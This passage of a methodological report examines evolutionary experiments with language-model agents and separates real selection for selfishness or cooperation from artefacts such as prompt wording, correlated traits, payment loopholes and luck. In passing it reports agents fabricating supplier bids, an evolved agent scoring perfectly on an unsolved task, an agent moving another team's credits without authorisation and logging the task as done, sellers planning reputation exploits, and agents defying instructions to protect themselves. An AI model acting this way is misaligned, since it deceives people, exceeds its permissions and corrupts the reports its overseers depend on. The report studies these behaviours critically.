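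The researchers defined the selfish type this way because an agent that cared for its young would be hard to tell apart from a kin-focused one. But their prompt also allows kin-focused agents to rob, attack or kill outsiders. In practice only selfish agents robbed, but kin-focused agents in the baseline benefited from the universal agents' help and put their surplus into their own families. They survived in six of the eight baseline runs, more often than any other type. If readers count living off unrelated agents as selfish, the baseline seems much weaker evidence that selfishness fails.

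The agents' instructions also encouraged them to police one another. In three of the four settings, agents could see each other's types. Every agent filled in a memory form that had entries for whether the winner of a hunt was a free rider and how to retaliate. The instructions told agents to start planning retaliation if the winner had not shared after three steps. In the four runs with hidden types, selfish lineages lasted about 30 steps longer, but none survived to the end. Those runs used the same birth rule and memory form, so they don't show that selfishness fails in general.

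Under scarcity, a selfish agent attacked the other selfish founder because it saw a member of its own type as the most dangerous competitor. This pattern probably came from the model, because the rules give little reason to attack in a population of eight. A fight uses 1 of the attacker's points and removes 6 of the victim's if it succeeds, but the attacker gains none. A run with scripted selfish agents that never fight each other would show how much these attacks contributed to the type's failure.

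Scripts could also test the birth rule. An experimenter could raise a newborn's points in steps from 3 to 10, the amount the parent loses, and repeat the invasion test at each step with and without retaliation. If the selfish script began to invade somewhere in that range, the finding would depend on a number the designers chose. The experimenter would also need to settle how strong the prey is, because the prompt gives prey about 13 points and the settings table gives 5. A successful blow removes 6 points, so a kill would take three blows at 13 points but usually only one at 5. If the table is right, hunters might need each other much less than the prompt suggests.

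Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and the kin-focused type again did best. They present this as evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one model. We would also expect this result if the rules mostly determined the outcome. Changing the rules would help separate the two explanations.

### Trade along a range of upkeep

Varying even one setting can show how much a conclusion depends on it. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied upkeep in a grid world where 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could gather, move, trade, train, rest and attack. The Yerkes-Dodson law, a psychological law from 1908, states that performance is best at a medium level of stress. Pasichnyk expected cooperation, measured by completed trades, to follow the same curve.

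Eight food sites each produced 3 units a turn, so the world could supply at most 24 units a turn. Dividing 24 by the upkeep per agent gives the largest population the food could support.

| Upkeep | Agents the food could support | Turns played | Trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 60 | 11 | 1.7 | 76 |
| 4 | 6 | 60 | 12 | 2.2 | 63 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 60 | 29 | 6.9 | 61 |
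| 6 | 4 | 58 | 16 | 5.2 | 39 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 20 | 8 | 4.0 | 19 |

The number of trades barely changed between an upkeep of 2 and 4, more than doubled at 5 and then fell. A researcher could therefore conclude that hardship encourages cooperation by comparing only 4 and 5, or that it discourages cooperation by comparing only 5 and 7. Trades fell above 5 partly because agents died sooner and had fewer chances to trade. Per action, they completed more than twice as many trades at 7 as at 2, though fewer than at 5. Attacks fell as upkeep rose, but remained between about 10% and 15% of actions.

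The evidence for a peak is weak. Most upkeep levels had a single run, and a configuration error produced a second run at 2 instead of a run at 3. That second run had 12 trades, which Pasichnyk takes as a sign that results vary little. But three runs on an earlier version of the simulation, with the same upkeep of 2 and the same number of resource sites, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. If the current version varies anywhere near as much, one run with 29 trades can't establish a peak.

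The food could not support all 16 agents even at the lowest upkeep, so the sweep compares only degrees of overcrowding. It also had no births or inheritance, so it shows how one model behaved under different upkeeps. A population evolving at each level might come to behave differently. For example, agents that traded at an upkeep of 5 might leave more offspring than others, or they might feed competitors that later replace them.

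In a separate run with reproduction and an upkeep of 2, agents made no attacks, compared with 76 in the first run at that upkeep. Pasichnyk attributes the difference to competition for mates. But the separate run also used a smaller grid, fewer turns and a new action for sending messages, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

### An audit of the studies

Anyone can ask the same questions of any experiment in a few minutes. To test whether selfishness or cooperation evolves, an experiment must let some agents leave more copies than others and let agents affect one another's success. The last column lists what each design left undecided.

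| Study | Resource and inflow | Births | Taking | Helping | Outcomes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Slices of processor time, fixed memory | Programs copy themselves and older ones are removed | Running a neighbour's code | No | Parasites or none, but not generosity |
| Avida, standard version | Processor time, with bonuses that never run out | Each newborn replaces another program | Only by displacing neighbours | No | Better copying and problem-solving |
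| Polyworld | Energy from food | Parents pay part of their energy | Killing and eating | Energy for offspring | Predation and parental care |
| MONEE robots | Credits for pucks | Eggs choose among the genomes they receive | No direct way | No | Collecting or merely spreading genomes |
| Leibo and colleagues' islands | Rewards in a game | Fixed numbers per species, moved between islands | Crowding others | No direct way | Where a species lives, but not which species survives |
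| Hamon and colleagues' foragers | Food that regrows | A copy after enough time above an energy threshold | Eating shared food | Sparing food | Greed, restraint or collapse |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues' feeders | Food at a constant rate | Bought with energy, up to 2,500 agents | Only by eating food first | Feeding a neighbour | Feeding relatives, anyone or no one |
| Vallinder and Hughes's donor game | Units that double when given | The richest half survive and advise new agents | Keeping what others gave | Donations | Generosity or refusal, though rewriting could cause either |
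| Repeated prisoner's dilemma with 50 GPT-4o agents | Payoffs from the game | Prompts copied with mutation | Exploiting a cooperator | Cooperating | Both |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' market | Currency from unlimited wages | Copies of high earners replace the bankrupt | No | No | Accuracy and token use only |
| Hansen and colleagues' Energy Society | Energy from 12 jobs a round, or six | None | Sabotage, in one variant | Donations | Behaviour during a run, but no selection |
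| TerraLingua | Energy from food | Bought for 50 units | Any amount from a visible agent | Gifts | Both |
| Ying and colleagues' bidding | One contract per scenario | None, but a bidder rewrites its instructions | Winning by lying | No | More or less deception |
| Gupta and colleagues' lake, language-model version | Fish that regrow | None | Overfishing | Restraint | Survival or collapse of a group, but no selection |
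| Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherers | Health points from plants and prey | Bought for 10 points, with 3 for the child | Robbing, or keeping a shared kill | Gifts | Both, with the birth rule weighted against the selfish type |
| Pasichnyk's upkeep sweep | At most 24 units of food a turn, plus tokens | None | No, though agents could injure each other | Trade | Behaviour at each upkeep, but no selection |

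## Faults that look like evolved selfishness or cooperation

Even when the rules allow either selfishness or cooperation to evolve, a run can end with agents that look selfish or generous although selection never favoured that behaviour. The trait may have come along with something else that the rules reward, or the model may have behaved that way before the first round. Prompt wording, a loophole in the accounts or early luck can also produce it. An experimenter can tell these faults apart, but usually only from records made during the run.

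### Traits that nobody priced

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues shows how a trait can change under selection when no rule rewards the change. Its 20 agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with 1,000 units of currency each. They solved problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They had no memory, got no feedback, and weren't told how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts for replacement agents wasn't given the payment rules either, so it couldn't steer the prompts towards profit.

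The researchers ran three conditions ten times each. Two were markets in which every answer earned 100 units. One market fined wrong answers 500 units, and the other charged one unit per token. In the third condition, the neutral run, there was no money, and each round the researchers replaced two random agents with mutated copies of random parents.

| Average over ten runs | Fines for errors | Charge for tokens | Neutral run |
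|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founders with living descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the final population in the largest family | 47% | 93% | 32% |

To break even, an agent needed at least 80% accuracy under the fines, or at most 100 tokens per answer under the token charge. At the start, the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in both markets. Under the token charge, selection therefore favoured agents that wrote less, which were mostly the ones that got the problems wrong. In the last round under that charge, the average agent still used 160 tokens and lost 60 units, which means much of the population was still relying on its starting balance.

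Accuracy fell because the token charge favored agents that wrote less, and a model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens per problem and accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral run, so the link comes from the model rather than from selection. Biologists would call accuracy a correlated trait here, meaning one that changes under selection because it is linked to the trait the rules reward. With a correlation of 0.82, if parents use half a standard deviation fewer tokens than average, their accuracy will be about 0.41 standard deviations below average. The token charge produced the prompt "You are a silent calculator", while the fines produced "Double-check your calculations".

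Pilgrim and colleagues' comparison with the selfishness Hendrycks describes has some force if the losers are people, because the agent gains by doing less and whoever relies on its work loses. They note that no agent was pursuing its own interest, but Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on intent.

The useless answers don't resemble selfishness among the agents, because they took nothing from competitors. They were more like shoddy piecework than predation. There was also no buyer who used the answers and could refuse to pay for bad ones or go to another seller. Such a buyer would have made the token market more like the one with fines.

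The same mechanism could mislead a study of selfishness. Suppose agents in the invented world pay for tokens, and a variant with a terse prompt saves 3 credits a round by keeping its working short. The variant also ignores its neighbours' questions, though answering them would cost only 0.1 credits. As it spreads, sharing collapses, and the experimenter may conclude that selfishness evolved. But the logs would show everything the agents write getting shorter at once, including private notes that no other agent reads, which suggests that selection favoured short output.

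To check, the experimenter can compare sharers and non-sharers that use similar numbers of tokens. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a general method for this, which predicts the number of offspring from several traits together to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. But token use and accuracy are so closely linked that few agents differ in only one of them. A more convincing test is to give every agent a free allowance of tokens for messages, or switch off the token charge altogether, and see whether sharing still declines.

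### Habits the model had from the start

A language model has habits from its training, and an experimenter who looks only at the last generation may mistake them for results of selection. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid where they could gather food, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt listed these actions and the energy each one used, but set no goal. Agents in this simulation sometimes attacked when resources were scarce, as mentioned earlier.

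The paper's summary reports attack rates above 80% under extreme scarcity "in the strongest models", but only one model, GPT-4o, exceeded 80%. The figure comes from separate trials that placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of its trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per model, in which case 83% means five attacks in six trials.

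To test obedience, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, every model but one always complied. When it led through poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while three larger models still complied every time. The researchers interpret the drop as self-preservation overriding the task. But even the fully compliant models got only about 7 cells north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. Agents that turned back may have been protecting themselves, or they may have judged that they would die before reaching the treasure.

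None of this can have evolved during the experiment. The two-agent trials tested unmodified models. In longer runs agents reproduced, up to a limit of 60, but parents and children had the same system prompt and the same unchanging model. An aggressive agent might have left more offspring than a peaceful one, but its children would have been no more aggressive than anyone else's, except perhaps because they lived in the same neighbourhood as their parent. Masumori and Ikegami don't claim that the behaviour evolved, and trace it to the human writing that the models learned from.

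They also found that adding one sentence, which told the agent it was a player in a simulation game, cut GPT-4o's attacks from five of six trials to one of six. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If the effect is real, it could also distort experiments that do evolve prompts. A model that rewrites prompts could add or drop such a phrase by accident, and the attack rate would change sharply before selection had any effect.

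Agents may also be acting out an experiment described in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this objection to a study in which paired agents earned points for choosing the same word and the whole population settled on shared conventions. They showed the payoff rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many also predicted that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the wording would help much. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original study's team, accepts that such contamination can hinder some experiments but denies that it rules out genuine population dynamics.

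The problem is common in the games that suit a study of selfishness. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulations with language-model agents. Six recent models read the instructions and correctly guessed the simulation's purpose in 65% of cases, and in about 91% of cases for public goods and common-pool games. The paper also describes Masumori and Ikegami's world as easy to recognise, because it follows Sugarscape, a famous simulation from 1996.

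A model's recognition of a game is less of a problem for an evolution experiment than for a study that treats agents as stand-ins for people. If a model recognizes the public goods game, it does so in the first round as well as the last, so only the change between them needs an explanation. The earlier test for aggression, which gives founders and final agents the same balances and opponents, can measure that change.

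That comparison still needs a neutral run, because a model that rewrites prompts may push them in one direction by itself. In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points, but it rose by 29 in the neutral run, which leaves 28 points attributable to selection. Under the token charge, accuracy fell by 27 points. Judging by the neutral run, it would otherwise have risen by 29, so selection may have lowered it by 56. Comparing only the first and last rounds would therefore have made selection's effect look about twice as large in the market that fined errors and about half as large under the token charge. The donor game had no neutral run, so we don't know how much of its change came from selection.

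These subtractions are rough. The neutral change was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be chance. The neutral run also replaced two agents a round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the market with fines, so its prompts were rewritten more. If the neutral change grows in proportion to births, rewriting accounts for only about 11 of the 57 points in that market and selection for 46. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two replacements to match or exceed the turnover in both markets. Based on their tests, they attribute three of the four changes to selection. They could not distinguish the fourth, the rise in tokens under the fines, from the neutral run.

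Removing money from the neutral run works when agents can't see their balance. Agents that can see it would behave differently in a world without money, so the neutral run has to keep the economy and break only the link between success and inheritance. In the invented world, this takes two changes:

```
when an agent reaches 100 credits:
    it pays 50 for a child as usual
    the child gets an altered copy of a random agent's prompt
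when an agent runs out of credits:
    swap its prompt with that of a random living agent
    then remove it
```

In a neutral control run, the experimenter shuffles prompts among the agents. Births and deaths still depend on money, but which prompts multiply or disappear is random. If agents keep memories that shape their behaviour, the memories have to move with the prompts. The experimenter should also run enough controls to tell selection from chance. With 19 neutral runs, a selected run would land beyond all of them in the predicted direction at most one time in twenty if selection had no effect.

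A change in the model can look like evolution too. If the hosting company updates the model partway through a run, every agent's behaviour may shift at once. Selection changes a population through births and deaths, so a sudden change across all families in the same round, including in older agents, suggests that the model changed. Fixing the model version prevents this. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model throughout its lifetime.

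### Prompts that state the goal

Instructions can produce ruthless competition without evolution. Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, each model was told to make more money than the others. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of 11,182 dollars, but it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Many experiments would count this behaviour as selfish, but the test had no births, and the model was dishonestly pursuing the goal its prompt had set. Instructions can also encourage generosity, as in Hansen and colleagues' Energy Society, where agents made donations when their goal was the group's total energy.

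Experimenters often put a goal in the founder's prompt. If that prompt contains "maximise your credits", every descendant may inherit the phrase, and the final population will look greedy whether or not greedier agents left more offspring. The instruction for mutation can also introduce a goal. A model told to "improve this prompt so that the agent earns more" is designing the next generation with foresight, and may add theft or reputation-building before selection has tested either. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this by asking only for a rewrite "with variation".

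A trait that the prompt tells agents to have is usually strong from the first round and changes with the prompt's wording. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a rerun of a fake news simulation whose original prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their beliefs. Without that line, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. The paper's broader audit found that 50.6% of prompts steered agents excessively, but this finding is less secure. Language models judged the prompts, and they agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations. They often objected to harmless descriptions of personality.

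The experimenter can start separate runs under the same rules from a selfish prompt, a generous one and one with no goal. If all three end up behaving similarly, selection is the likely cause. If each keeps the behaviour it started with, the instructions may be responsible, although the runs may also have been too short. If the share of prompts containing "maximise your credits" falls more slowly than in neutral runs, selection is probably favouring the phrase.

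Agents still need to know what they can do, and even a list of actions can suggest a goal. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt said that agents could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, which gives a motive as well as an action. They saw similar behaviour with milder wordings in preliminary tests, so the phrase may not have mattered much there. Describing gifts and thefts in the same form, including the amount each transfers, is an easy precaution.

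Experimenters can legitimately give some founders a selfish prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did with their hunter-gatherers. The result then shows whether the selfish type spreads under the rules, but it isn't evidence that agents became selfish.

### Credits without work

Agents may find a way to raise their recorded balance without doing the work it was meant to reward. If that balance determines which agents reproduce, a variant that exploits the accounting can spread faster than any variant that does the work.

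Evolving systems have already done this with scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent that rewrote its own program, tested the new versions on programming problems and kept the working ones in an archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of children it already had. The system went from solving 20% of the problems in one standard test to solving 50%, but it also produced an agent that got a perfect score on a task it hadn't solved. Under a rule that turns scores or balances into offspring, such an agent's descendants would fill the population.

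An agent can also cover a gap with money it has no right to use. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares two agents that each tried the official way to fund a task and were left 500 credits short. One, running on GPT-5.5, reported the shortfall. The other, on GLM-5.1, transferred credits from another team and recorded the task as complete. Its final message described the transfer as open and said the finance department could reconcile it later. These two selected examples don't show how often either model does this, but they show why an experimenter can't rely on agents' own reports.

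Whether such an exploit counts as selfish depends on where the money comes from. Suppose the 300 credits in the invented world were wages for 20 jobs at 15 credits each, and one agent found that it could submit the same job twice. If the system created new credits for the second payment, no other agent would lose anything. If the second payment came out of the 300, another agent would go unpaid, and the double claim would meet this report's definition of selfish behaviour. The selfishness would be real and inherited, but the finding would be about a payment bug, and the behaviour would disappear once the experimenter fixed the bug.

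A ledger of every transaction is the main defence. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a town of 100 agents simulated over 26 weeks. Its ledger records each transaction, the total amount of money is conserved, and an independent audit can confirm this. Checking the total catches created money but misses the double claim from a fixed fund, because the total stays correct. So each wage entry also needs the job's number and a record that the job was done. The warning sign is an agent that receives more credits per completed job than the going rate.

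Agents should only be able to request payments. A separate program that they can't edit should check each request and change the balances. If a loophole turns up during a run, the experimenter should fix it and start again from the founders, because otherwise the population would still descend from the agents that exploited the loophole.

Agents can also exploit time limits and records of identity. In the simulated marketplace of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every seller agent planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad reputation would no longer matter, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. These were plans, not completed frauds. An evolution experiment can create the same loopholes by announcing the last round or by giving newborns a clean record, which could let a thief pass its gains to a child that nobody has reason to punish.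 Keeping the end of the run secret closes the first loophole, and letting agents see a newcomer's parent narrows the second.

### Luck and early wealth

Assigning starting balances at random removes bias on average, but a single run can still be badly unbalanced. In the staggered version of the invented world, only the ten richest of the 20 agents have a child by round 20. If the experimenter assigns ten selfish and ten generous prompts at random, six or more of the selfish prompts go to these richer agents about a third of the time. In those runs, the selfish agents average at least 0.6 children each and the generous ones at most 0.4, so the selfish agents look at least 50% fitter even if they have done nothing selfish.

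Comparing agents with similar starting balances exposes the error. All ten richer agents have a child and none of the ten poorer ones do, whichever prompt they carry. In a real run, behaviour and wealth both matter, so the experimenter needs to measure both. One way to measure behaviour is to test each founder's prompt after the run in a standard world, with 50 credits and a fixed set of opponents, and record how often it takes from others. The experimenter can then predict each founder's number of offspring from that test score and its starting balance together. If the balance predicts offspring and the score adds almost nothing, the selfish variant spread because it started rich.

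Repeating the run with the same prompts but reshuffled balances gives stronger evidence, because a prompt with a real advantage should keep it whatever balance it starts with. Including several exact copies of one prompt in the same run also helps, because any difference in how many offspring they leave comes from circumstances and so directly measures luck.

The test scores also show whether the trait passes from parent to child. If the children of frequent thieves steal no more often than other children, selection cannot make stealing more common, however many offspring thieves leave. This can happen when the model rewrites prompts so freely that it drops their main instruction.

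A family's size is weak evidence of selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs, only about seven of the 20 founding families survived 25 rounds, and the largest grew from 5% of the population to 32% by chance. In the market with fines, where accuracy clearly responded to selection, the largest family held 47%, which is not dramatically more. A selfish founder's descendants could therefore come to make up a third of the population by chance.

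Relatives also shouldn't count as independent evidence. If 300 selfish agents descend from one founder, they represent one success repeated by inheritance. Pilgrim and colleagues collected 15,000 rounds of individual behaviour but compared conditions using one average per run, because agents within a run resemble each other. This left ten data points per condition.

### What to log each round

The experimenter has to decide what to record before the run, since a missing balance or prompt is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Saving a complete copy of the world every few rounds also lets the experimenter test ancestors and descendants under equal conditions later. The neutral runs need the same records as the runs with selection.

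| Quantity | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Every movement of credits, with payer, recipient, reason and job number | Payment without work, and theft disguised as trade |
| Total balances, inflow, upkeep, fees and credits that other rules destroy | Credits that appear or vanish without a rule |
| Each agent's balance at the start and end of the round | Attacks by agents that are close to bankruptcy |
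| Each birth, with the parent, its balance and the child's starting balance | Inherited wealth and families that spread by luck |
| Each death, with its cause | Agents that die from attacks, old age or a shared collapse |
| The full prompt of every agent and of its parent | Bias in the rewriting, and goals written into the prompt |
| Everything an agent saw before it acted | Behaviour that a message or instruction prompted |
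| Tokens used for work, messages and reading, counted separately | Sharing that declines only because agents write less |
| Quality of work, even if the rules don't reward it | Correlated traits |
| Gifts and thefts, including failed attempts, and the opportunities for each | Behaviour that changed only because circumstances did |
| Model version, settings, failed calls and interventions by the experimenter | Changes that affect every agent at once |

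A rise in thefts can look like growing selfishness if the log records only the thefts and not the opportunities to steal. If thefts rise from 10 a round to 20 while the population grows from 20 agents to 40, the rate per agent hasn't changed. If the agents have also crowded together, so that each can reach twice as many neighbours, they are stealing half as often per opportunity.
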